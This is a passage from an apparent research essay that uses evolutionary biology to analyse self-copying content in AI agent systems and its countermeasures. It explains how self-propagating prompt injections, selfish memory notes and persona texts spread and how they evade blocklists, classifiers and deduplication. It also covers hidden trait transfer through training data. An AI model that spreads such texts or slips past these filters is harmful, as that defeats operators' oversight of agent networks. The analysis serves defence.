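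In a memory store, shuffling would mean varying which memories appear together. *When to Forget* tested this in a simulation with one valuable memory and one nearly useless hitchhiker. When the program always retrieved them together, both scored about 0.49. When the valuable memory appeared alone in 10% of tasks, the scores were still close, at 0.496 and 0.490. They began to differ clearly when it appeared alone in about 30% of tasks, although that threshold would vary with the tasks and memories.

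The same problem appeared with real text and a standard search program. A note on reversing Python lists and a note on other list methods both ended with a score of 0.77, although the second did not help with reversing lists. The search program kept retrieving them together because their subjects were similar. Retrieving such notes separately would reveal the difference in their usefulness, but it would also separate notes that are useful only in combination.

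### Does dropout replace recombination?

Gradient descent has no step that moves parts of a network into new combinations. This could matter if a group of units protected one another from updates, because they would keep the same partners throughout training. Dropout arguably serves a similar purpose to such a step, because a unit can't rely on partners that dropout may switch off.

The comparison is only partly right, because the switched-off units return at the next step with the same partners, whereas recombination produces new combinations that offspring inherit. Dropout may also favor redundancy. Suppose a circuit needs ten units and dropout switches off each one in 10% of steps. All ten are then on in only 35% of steps, but if each unit has a spare that can replace it, the circuit works in 90% of steps. Spares would also make a harmful circuit harder for engineers to remove.

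This worry is reasonable, but dropout doesn't favour harmful circuits over useful ones. Gradient descent strengthens spare copies only if they reduce the loss, so a circuit that does nothing useful doesn't benefit from them. Gradient descent also needs recombination less, because it calculates a separate slope for every weight. Natural selection can act on a gene separately from its neighbours only if recombination places it alongside different genes. The missing counterpart is therefore a real difference, but probably not a serious weakness in ordinary training. No experiment on selfish circuits supports either the worry or this reply.

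### Credit by removal

An agent that scores memories by how often tasks succeed can misjudge them for several reasons. More data doesn't necessarily help. Yang and colleagues show that the expected squared error of a memory's estimated success rate is:

a² + σ²/n

- n is the number of times the program has retrieved the memory.
- σ² is the variance of the results.
- a is how much better tasks with this memory go for reasons other than the memory itself, such as the notes beside it.

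If a is 0.2 and σ² is 0.25, the error is 0.05 after 25 retrievals and 0.0401 after 2,500. Collecting more data does not remove the bias. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) acknowledges that its scores have this limitation.

The bias can also lower the scores of good memories. In another *When to Forget* simulation, some valuable memories appeared only in hard tasks, which usually failed, so the scores correlated negatively with the memories' true value (−0.33). Looking only at hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14, still weak.

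A more direct method is to remove a memory and see whether the result gets worse. In the memory example, tasks succeed 90% of the time with a useful note and 60% with the selfish one. Suppose they succeed 70% of the time with no note. The useful note then raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, and the selfish one lowers it by 10. A program that copied only notes that raise the success rate would not copy the selfish note, however often its wording led to its retrieval.

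This takes extra work. Detecting the difference between 60% and 70% with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) requires about 180 tasks with the note and 180 without it.

*MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the noise by replaying the same moment of a task with and without a memory. In 86.9% of 1,041 such comparisons in simulated household tasks, the memory made no measurable difference to the agent's behaviour. A memory's relevance to the current situation had almost no correlation with its usefulness (−0.011). This suggests that a selfish memory could be retrieved very often without being useful at all.

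Replaying every decision would take too much computation in normal use, so Guo and colleagues trained a small program to predict a memory's contribution from features such as its age, type and overlap with other memories. With space for 500 tokens of memory, the agent completed 86.6% of tasks, compared with 65.7% when a standard search program chose memories by matching words. The tests did not measure resistance to self-promotion, and a useless memory with the right features might still get a high prediction.

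Copies can also mask each other's effects. If the prompt contains two copies of a harmful note and either is enough to mislead the agent, removing one changes nothing, so both seem harmless. Two copies of a useful note would likewise both seem useless. Guo and colleagues address this by testing each memory alongside different selections of the others, from none to a full prompt. Another solution would be to remove all similar notes together.

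The comparison also has to cover enough time. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) trained a model to rewrite its memory as it read through a document. Only one of the versions tested consistently did better than having no memory. That version gave each rewrite credit for its effects on later parts of the document.

### Holland's rules and Baum's market

Computer scientists faced this credit problem long before language models existed. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) describes the *classifier systems* John Holland developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Each contains many rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Each rule has a strength, and rules that match the current situation bid part of their strength for the right to act. The winners' bids go to the rules that acted one step earlier, so credit from a final reward passes back along the chain of rules.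 A genetic algorithm copies and recombines strong rules and replaces weak ones, so a rule that gains unearned strength also tends to be copied more.

Several rules were active at once and usually shared the reward, so a rule could gain strength it hadn't earned. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that a rule could profit just by being active when a reward arrived, even if it made the system worse. Suppose two rules earn a reward of 100 and get 50 each. If a third rule becomes active at the same time and lowers the reward to 90, each of the three gets 30.

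A later solution was Stewart Wilson's XCS system of 1995. According to Bull, it favours rules that accurately predict their own reward, instead of using strength to decide which rules to copy. A rule that is active in both good and bad situations predicts its reward poorly, so it is rarely copied even if its average reward is high.

Baum's solution was a market. Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, presented the Hayek machine, a collection of small programs that buy and sell the right to work on a problem. It has three main rules:

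- **Ownership.** One program at a time owns the whole problem, and only the owner can act on it or collect a reward.
- **Voluntary trade.** The highest bidder becomes the next owner and pays the previous one. An owner that wants to keep the problem can outbid the others and pay itself.
- **Conservation of money.** Whatever one program pays, another receives.

A program's profit is any reward it collects, plus the next program's bid, minus its own bid. A program that buys the problem for 40 gains 20 if it makes enough progress that the next program pays 60, and loses 10 if it does damage and the next program pays only 30. Rich programs produce mutated copies of themselves, and the system deletes programs whose wealth falls below their starting capital. As long as the other programs trade sensibly, a new one can profit only by increasing what the whole system earns.

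Baum and Durdanovic tested a later version on puzzles in which programs had to rearrange coloured blocks to match a target stack. The programs began as random code and earned a reward only for a complete solution. With a built-in function that counted correctly placed blocks, the best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200-block stacks. Competing methods solved puzzles with stacks of at most eight blocks.

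The researchers then deliberately broke the rules by letting the system create money, and programs evolved to exploit the new source instead of solving the hard puzzles. Since wealth led to copies, this is good evidence that components can multiply without serving the host's objective and without anyone designing them to. It also comes close to the counterfactual test, because conserving money removed the exploiters' advantage. Conservation also had to prevent losses, because the market collapsed into almost random programs when money leaked out too quickly.

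In another run, the researchers chose each winner at random, with probability proportional to its bid, and the system never solved puzzles with more than six blocks. Suppose the owner bids 90 and its only rival bids 10. The rival then gets the problem one time in ten, paying 10 for something worth 90 to the owner. Random choice can help in a memory store, where the ranking is biased, but it harms a market that relies on bids to protect ownership.

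A language model's prompt is more like Holland's system than Baum's, because several notes influence an answer at once and none of them owns the result. Allowing only one note per task would make ownership clear, but the agent could no longer combine advice from different notes.

### Copying machinery that components can't edit

Ownership has little effect if one program can rewrite another, so *Markets and Computation* proposes encapsulation, in which programs can exchange messages but can't directly read or change each other's contents. Lenat protected a layer of Eurisko's code for a similar reason. In organisms, many genes across the genome build the machinery of meiosis, so a single gene can't easily take it over. The maize chromosome Ab10 partly gets around this by supplying its own motor proteins.

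Preventing components from editing each other isn't enough to make copying fair. Tierra's parasites couldn't overwrite their neighbours but could still use their copying code. Likewise, the wording of a note or tool description can influence a retrieval program without changing the program. To prevent this, a separate program could write every description in a standard form, so that authors couldn't make their tools sound better than equivalent ones. But the agent would lose any useful information that the standard form left out.

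### Clean starting copies

Mitochondria, the organelles that supply cells with energy, have their own DNA and multiply inside cells. A variant that multiplies faster could spread within a body even if it produced less energy. In most animals, offspring inherit mitochondria only from their mother, so the two parents' variants don't compete in the same body. The drawback is that natural selection can then favor mitochondrial variants that help female reproduction, even if they harm male reproduction. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial variants stop the production of pollen, which leaves the plant more resources for seeds.

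A body that starts as a single cell also has little internal variation for selection to act on. If each new host starts with n copies of a component, drawn at random from a large mixed pool, on average 1/n of the variation lies between hosts. That share is only 1% with 100 starting copies and rises to 100% with one. When hosts start with one copy, copying inside them can't change the component's frequency until a new variant arises.

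A company could do something similar by starting every agent from one tested set of prompts and notes and regularly resetting them to it. In the memory example, the selfish note takes ten generations to grow from 1% to 15% of the store, so a reset every ten generations would keep it from taking over. Each reset would also erase everything useful the agent had learned in that time. If the starting set contained a selfish note, every agent would have it, so selection between agents couldn't remove it.

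The experiments on repeated training and agent memory partly support resets. In preference training, restarting from the original weights mostly kept traits from growing, and agents did better when they discarded their rules after each task. But a reset has to cover every transmission channel, because the preference for owls still passed through training data and self-spreading texts survived in identity files.

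### The problem with mixing

Mixing components makes selfish ones easier to expose, but it also helps them spread. Under Hickey's condition, a harmful transposon can spread only if different lineages mate, and recombination acts on the chromosomes that mating brings together. The process that separates a killer gene from its protection therefore also exposes new rivals to it. Without mixing, a selfish component stays in one lineage, but selection can't separate it from the useful components around it.

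Suppose 20 teams of agents have separate memory stores of equal size, and a selfish note arises in one of them. It can never make up more than 5% of all notes. But if it always appears beside that team's best note, you can't tell from success rates that it is useless. If the teams combine their stores, the note will appear beside many other notes, which makes it easier to judge, but it can then spread to all 20 teams.

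AI developers can test a component alongside new ones without letting it reproduce there, an option that organisms lack. A replay like those in *MemCredit* could put one team's note into another team's prompt, record the effect and then discard the result. Only notes that helped would move to the other team's store. This is still a proposal, since Guo and colleagues used replays to choose memories for an agent, not to control what moves between teams. It also requires running the same task twice, which is easy in a simulated household but much harder in a negotiation with a real customer.

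## Countermeasures that detect and suppress copies

Fair meiosis limits selfish elements without identifying any of them. Organisms also have mechanisms that find and silence particular elements or any duplicated sequence. Filters and deduplication programs do something similar in AI systems.

### The parliament of genes

A selfish element benefits itself and any genes inherited with it, but harms the organism that the other genes depend on. The biologist Egbert Leigh argued that these other genes all benefit from suppressing it, and that they usually succeed because there are so many more of them. Leigh called this idea the "parliament of genes", a name the University of Oxford traces to the 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*.

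In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Scott and West (2019) tested the argument with a model of *trait distorters*, genes that gain by shifting a trait away from its best value for the organism. One example is a gene on the X chromosome that kills sperm with a Y chromosome, so males that carry it have mostly daughters. In the main model, carriers pass the distorter to a share k of their offspring and lose a fraction c of their fitness. The distorter spreads if 2k(1 − c) is greater than 1, the same threshold as for a rare driver.

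A suppressor elsewhere in the genome switches the distorter off, at a cost of a fraction d of the organism's fitness. If every organism already has the distorter, a rare suppressor multiplies each generation by:

(1 − d) / (1 − c)

The suppressor therefore spreads if it does less harm than it prevents. Suppose its own harm, d, is 1%. If the distorter's harm is 20%, the suppressor's frequency grows by 24% per generation and rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100 in about 22 generations. If the distorter's harm is 2%, this takes about 450 generations. If the distorter's harm is only 0.5%, the suppressor does not spread.

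Scott and West expect suppression to reduce fitness only slightly in practice. The fruit fly suppressor *Nmy*, for instance, only destroys the RNA of a gene that distorts the sex ratio. Distorters that do little harm also tend to become more harmful, because selection among them favours variants with higher transmission even if they do more damage. Many eventually become harmful enough for a suppressor to spread.

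A suppressor still has to arise by mutation, and the distorter does harm in the meantime. If θ is the share of the genome that gains from the distortion, the long-run average is approximately:

average distortion = full distortion × θ / (1 − θ) × (rate of new distorters / rate of new suppressors)

Both rates are per gene. In human females, the X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus could all gain from a surplus of daughters, and together they make up about 4% of the genome. If the two rates were equal, the average distortion would be about 4% of its full strength.

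The model leaves out transposons and drivers like *Segregation Distorter*, which spread without shifting a trait. Other genes can suppress these too, as Chang and colleagues found in more than half of their fly strains. But *Ancient gene drives* describes drivers that have stayed at stable intermediate frequencies, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years.

Suppressors can also be selfish. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes a fission yeast gene that protects only the spores that inherit it. The driver's poison kills the others, which gives the suppressor a transmission advantage. A warning that includes an instruction to copy it to every other agent could spread similarly, whether or not the threat was real.

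The trade-off is slightly different for a company's filter, because it has to check every message, including harmless ones. If the filter uses 1% of the company's computing and infected agents lose 20% of their output, the benefit outweighs the overhead only when more than 5% of agents are infected. A company can still install the filter before infections reach that level, because people, unlike natural selection, can anticipate an outbreak.

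### piRNAs

Animals use short RNA molecules called *piRNAs* to silence transposons in the tissues that produce eggs and sperm. Parhad and Theurkauf (2018), in *Rapid evolution and conserved function of the piRNA pathway*, describe how a fly population acquires protection against a new transposon:

1. The transposon multiplies freely at first, because no piRNA matches it.
2. Eventually a copy lands in a *piRNA cluster*, a part of the genome that contains the remains of many earlier transposons.
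3. Cells transcribe the cluster into long RNA molecules and cut them into piRNAs, some of which now match the new transposon.
4. The piRNAs guide proteins to matching RNA. Some of these proteins cut up the transposon's RNA, while another switches off its copies throughout the genome.
5. The cut RNA provides material for more piRNAs, so a more active transposon provokes a stronger response.

The cluster works as a record of past invaders. A cell can recognize a transposon from a sample of its sequence, without any information about what the transposon does, but the cell can't get that sample until the transposon has started to spread.

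Biologists have been able to reconstruct a recent case of this. *Retrovirus insertions in host transcripts trigger de novo piRNA immunity* (Rafanel, Protsenko and colleagues, 2026) studies *Tirant*, a transposon that can form virus particles and probably entered *Drosophila melanogaster* from a related species between 1940 and 1950. The paper compares fly strains that geneticists collected between 1930 and 1970. Two strains had no *Tirant*, and all the others produced piRNAs against it, though in very different amounts.

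In most of the protected strains, *Tirant* had landed in a known piRNA cluster called *flamenco*. But protection could also arise when *Tirant* landed backwards near the end of an ordinary gene. When cells transcribed that gene, they also produced a reversed copy of *Tirant*'s sequence and made piRNAs from it. A transposon can therefore trigger the defence from many more places than is usually assumed.

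### Zinc fingers and the cost of escape

KRAB zinc-finger proteins bind to particular DNA sequences and attract other proteins that silence the surrounding DNA. *Spotting the enemy within* describes a proposal that piRNAs silence a new transposon first and zinc-finger proteins later evolve to take over. These proteins become unnecessary once mutations have disabled the transposon.

Jacobs, Greenberg and colleagues (2014), in *An evolutionary arms race between KRAB zinc-finger genes*, studied how zinc-finger proteins suppress transposons, using mouse cells that contained a human chromosome. Mice lack the zinc-finger proteins that evolved in primates, and many human transposons on the chromosome became active. Adding the human protein ZNF91 silenced a family of transposons called SVA but had no effect on another family, L1.

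A different protein, ZNF93, silences older L1 transposons by binding to a stretch of 129 DNA letters. About 12.5 million years ago, some L1 transposons lost this stretch and began to spread again. Jacobs and colleagues put the stretch back into a modern L1. The restored version jumped 1.76 times as often as the modern one when ZNF93 was absent, but only 24% as often when it was present.

These figures give a rough estimate of when escape pays. If a share x of hosts have a working ZNF93, the average jumping rate of the restored version, relative to the modern one, is:

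0.24x + 1.76(1 − x)

This falls below 1 when x exceeds one half, so losing the stretch becomes an advantage once more than half of hosts have the suppressor. The estimate comes from cultured cells, and the 1.76 has a standard error of 0.45. *The evolutionary entanglement of flipons with zinc fingers and retroelements* notes that a change to a single DNA letter, rather than a large deletion, can be enough for escape.

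A suppressor that reduces a transposon's harm without stopping its copying may help it spread. According to *Mini-heterochromatin domains constrain the cis-regulatory impact of SVA transposons*, SVA transposons still insert new copies into human egg and sperm lineages, while the protein ZNF91 limits their effect on nearby genes in the developing brain. This makes the insertions less harmful, so selection removes fewer of them. In terms of the Price equation, selection between hosts weakens while copying inside them continues. A filter that blocked the harmful actions of a self-copying text, but not the text itself, could have the same effect, because the owners of infected agents would have less reason to replace them.

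### Mutating every duplicate

Shortly before meiosis, the mould *Neurospora crassa* detects stretches of DNA that occur more than once and mutates both copies, a process called *repeat-induced point mutation*. The copies generally must be at least 400 letters long and more than about 80% identical. One round can change up to 30% of the C–G pairs in the duplicated DNA, and the cell often silences what remains.

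This works against transposons the mould has never encountered. *Recurrent Chromosome Destabilization Through Repeat-Mediated Rearrangements in a Fungal Pathogen* reports a similar result in another fungus. Mutations of this kind appeared in a newly duplicated region after a single meiosis, while offspring without the duplication had no excess of them.

The defence is very effective in *Neurospora*, whose sequenced genome contains no intact transposons. But it also mutates duplicated genes, which is how new genes often begin. One round of mutation gives each copy of a duplicated gene about an 80% chance of gaining a signal that cuts its protein short. Only eight of the mould's roughly 10,000 genes have a match closer than 80% elsewhere in the genome, and duplication seems to have almost stopped producing new genes.

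Another drawback of this defence may be that it indirectly causes mutations outside duplicated DNA. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Repeat-induced point mutation in Neurospora crassa causes the highest known mutation rate*, sequenced parents and offspring and found about 137 new mutations per genome in each sexual generation. Per DNA letter, this is about 100 times the highest rate known in any other cellular life. About five of the mutations were in protein-coding parts of genes. Most of those five were outside duplicated DNA, so the defence probably didn't cause them directly, but strains in which it was disabled had less than a tenth as many.

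*Neurospora* does keep some useful duplicates, including nearly 200 copies of a set of genes for its protein-making machinery, all in a protected region of the genome. Copies of the same genes outside that region have the usual mutations, so the protection depends on location, not sequence.

### Keeping the function and stopping the copying

A host can sometimes use a selfish element instead of destroying it. Vertebrates produce a huge variety of antibodies by cutting and rejoining segments of antibody genes in developing immune cells. The two proteins that make the cuts, RAG1 and RAG2, come from a transposon. *Transposable element-derived sequences in vertebrate development* dates their origin to about 500–600 million years ago and notes that they cut DNA much as a transposon does when it begins to jump.

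*New Genes Born-In or Invading Vertebrate Genomes* describes how the transposon landed in a gene for an immune receptor. Later changes suppressed its ability to jump, but its ability to cut DNA remained useful. The equivalent for a note that contains both good advice and a request for copies would be to delete the request and keep the advice.

### Defences in AI systems

| Defence | What it recognises | Useful sharing it could block |
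|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Exact text that someone has already identified | Reports that quote the text |
| Classifier | Features of known examples | Harmless messages with similar features |
| Deduplication | Repeated text | Standard instructions and independent confirmations |
| Provenance record | Copying | None, until someone acts on the record |
| Training to refuse | Requests for copies | Legitimate requests to pass something on |

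### Blocklists and classifiers

Like a piRNA cluster, a blocklist contains samples of past invaders, so it can't stop a text that nobody has recorded. It can also fail when a text's wording changes, and the wording changed in two of the texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues followed for 20 hops.

A classifier can recognise reworded versions, and it doesn't have to catch all of them to stop an outbreak. If a filter blocks a share f of transmissions, the reproduction number falls from R to R(1 − f), so the text dies out if f is greater than 1 − 1/R. If each carrier contacts five others and has a 50% chance of infecting each one, R is 2.5, and blocking just over 60% of transmissions is enough. But a reworded version that the filter blocks only half the time would have a reproduction number of 1.25 and could spread.

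False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose one message in 10,000 is self-copying, and the classifier catches 95% of those but flags 1% of ordinary messages. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000. If it deleted everything it flagged, more than 99% of the deleted messages would be ordinary.

A classifier that checks the meaning of training text would also miss subliminal learning, because a list of numbers contains nothing suspicious.

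### Deduplication

Developers remove repeated documents from training data partly because repetition wastes computation and makes models more likely to memorise the text. This would also reduce a thousand copies of a persona's manifesto to one, but one copy might still be enough to influence a model. Douglas mentions in *Persona Parasitology* that the amount of planted text needed to affect a model doesn't grow with the size of its training data.

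Deduplication can stop a note in a memory store from gaining an advantage by having many copies. The selfish note in the earlier example started at 1% of the store and took over by multiplying. If the store kept only one copy of each note, the selfish note would stay at 1% of the store and about 2% of retrievals, since the retrieval program would still pick it too often.

Deduplication depends on how a program measures similarity. A common method compares every run of, say, five consecutive words. A 104-word note contains 100 such runs. If a copy differs by one word in the middle, five runs change, so the two notes share 95 of 105 distinct runs, or about 90%. Changing every fifth word alters every run, which reduces the overlap to zero even though about 80% of the words are the same.

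Programs can compare meanings instead, but they may merge notes that differ in one important detail, such as whether to run the tests before or after an update. They would also miss copying that changes most of the content. When the hospital agent reuses a wrong table to answer questions about different illnesses, each record contains a different question, and the copied part is only a small piece of the record.

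Repetition can also be useful evidence. If ten agents independently find the same solution, it's more likely to be right than if only one does, but a store that keeps only one copy loses this information. A company could exempt some notes, such as official instructions in a protected folder. As in *Neurospora*, the exemption would depend on location, so the company would have to control what gets into the folder.

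### Provenance records

A *provenance record* lists where a component came from, who or what copied it, and when. Researchers can use it to tell ten independent discoveries from one discovery and nine copies, and to measure a note's reproduction number directly. Papadopoulos and colleagues had no such record for Moltbook, so they had to infer copying from similarities between posts.

If the software records which notes were in an agent's prompt when it wrote a new one, the record can capture copying even when the wording changes. But it can't show which of those notes influenced the new one, so all of them are possible parents. Suppose each prompt contains 20 randomly chosen notes, and 5% of the stored notes may descend from a harmful one. The chance that a new note has at least one of these suspect notes as a possible parent is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Deleting every possible descendant would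 soon remove most of the agents' work.

A text can also leave the recorded system and come back, such as through a public website or a user who pastes it into a new chat. Having many copies does not make a note selfish, since useful notes spread too. A company could use the record to choose which notes to test by removing them, starting with those that have many descendants and no obvious benefit.

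### Training models to refuse

Models can learn to recognise a request for copies even in text they have never seen. This may be why a short warning almost completely stopped the texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred. OpenAI now trains its models against self-copying injections. An attacker who removes the request may also remove what makes the text spread.

Refusal can't stop copying that happens outside the model, such as when a shared store saves every message word for word. It also can't stop a model from passing on a bias it hasn't detected. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect persuasion to become a more important route as developers close the easier technical ones, and warn that larger and more capable groups of agents may test the present defences much harder.

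A model that refused every request to pass something on would also refuse to forward useful messages, such as a security notice or a change of plan, so tests of refusal should also count how many ordinary requests the protected agents turn down. Developers could make an exception for requests from users and verified managers, but attackers would then have a reason to impersonate them.

### Selection for evasion

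A defence that catches some versions of a text and misses others changes which versions become common. If AI companies suppress spiral personas, Douglas expects the survivors to be subtler and to use channels that nobody monitors. Variants that spread by different routes should also become adapted to the defences on those routes. Filtering a forum, for example, would favour texts that pass that filter, but not necessarily ones that survive the cleaning of training data.

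The repeated distillation experiments give a small example of how this could begin. The filter that removed owls from the number lists favoured teachers that expressed their preference less openly, although smaller training sets may explain part of the difference. Nobody has tested whether repeated filtering would make a trait less open over many generations.

A leaky filter gives a text more chances to escape than a strict one does. Take the text with an R of 2.5, and suppose that one copy in 1,000 happens to change in a way that gets past the filter:

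| Share of transmissions blocked | R | Average copies before the chain dies out | Chance that a chain produces an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 0.9 | 9 | About 0.9% |
| 95% | 0.125 | 0.14 | About 0.014% |

Both filters stop the original text, but the weaker one allows about 63 times as many escapes. This estimate assumes that the text changes at random. An attacker who can test versions privately, as GPT-Red does with its prompts, could find an escape before releasing anything.

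Evasion is harder if it requires giving up something that helps with copying, as it did for the L1 transposons. Blocking a particular symbol, such as the spiral, hinders a text very little, because another symbol could probably replace it. Douglas suggests that changing how models use memory and how readily they adopt user-defined personas may work better, since many variants depend on these. But Douglas warns that such changes could do more harm than the problem they address if they removed all personality from models, and expects that training models to deny more firmly that they have a persona would mostly fail and might backfire.
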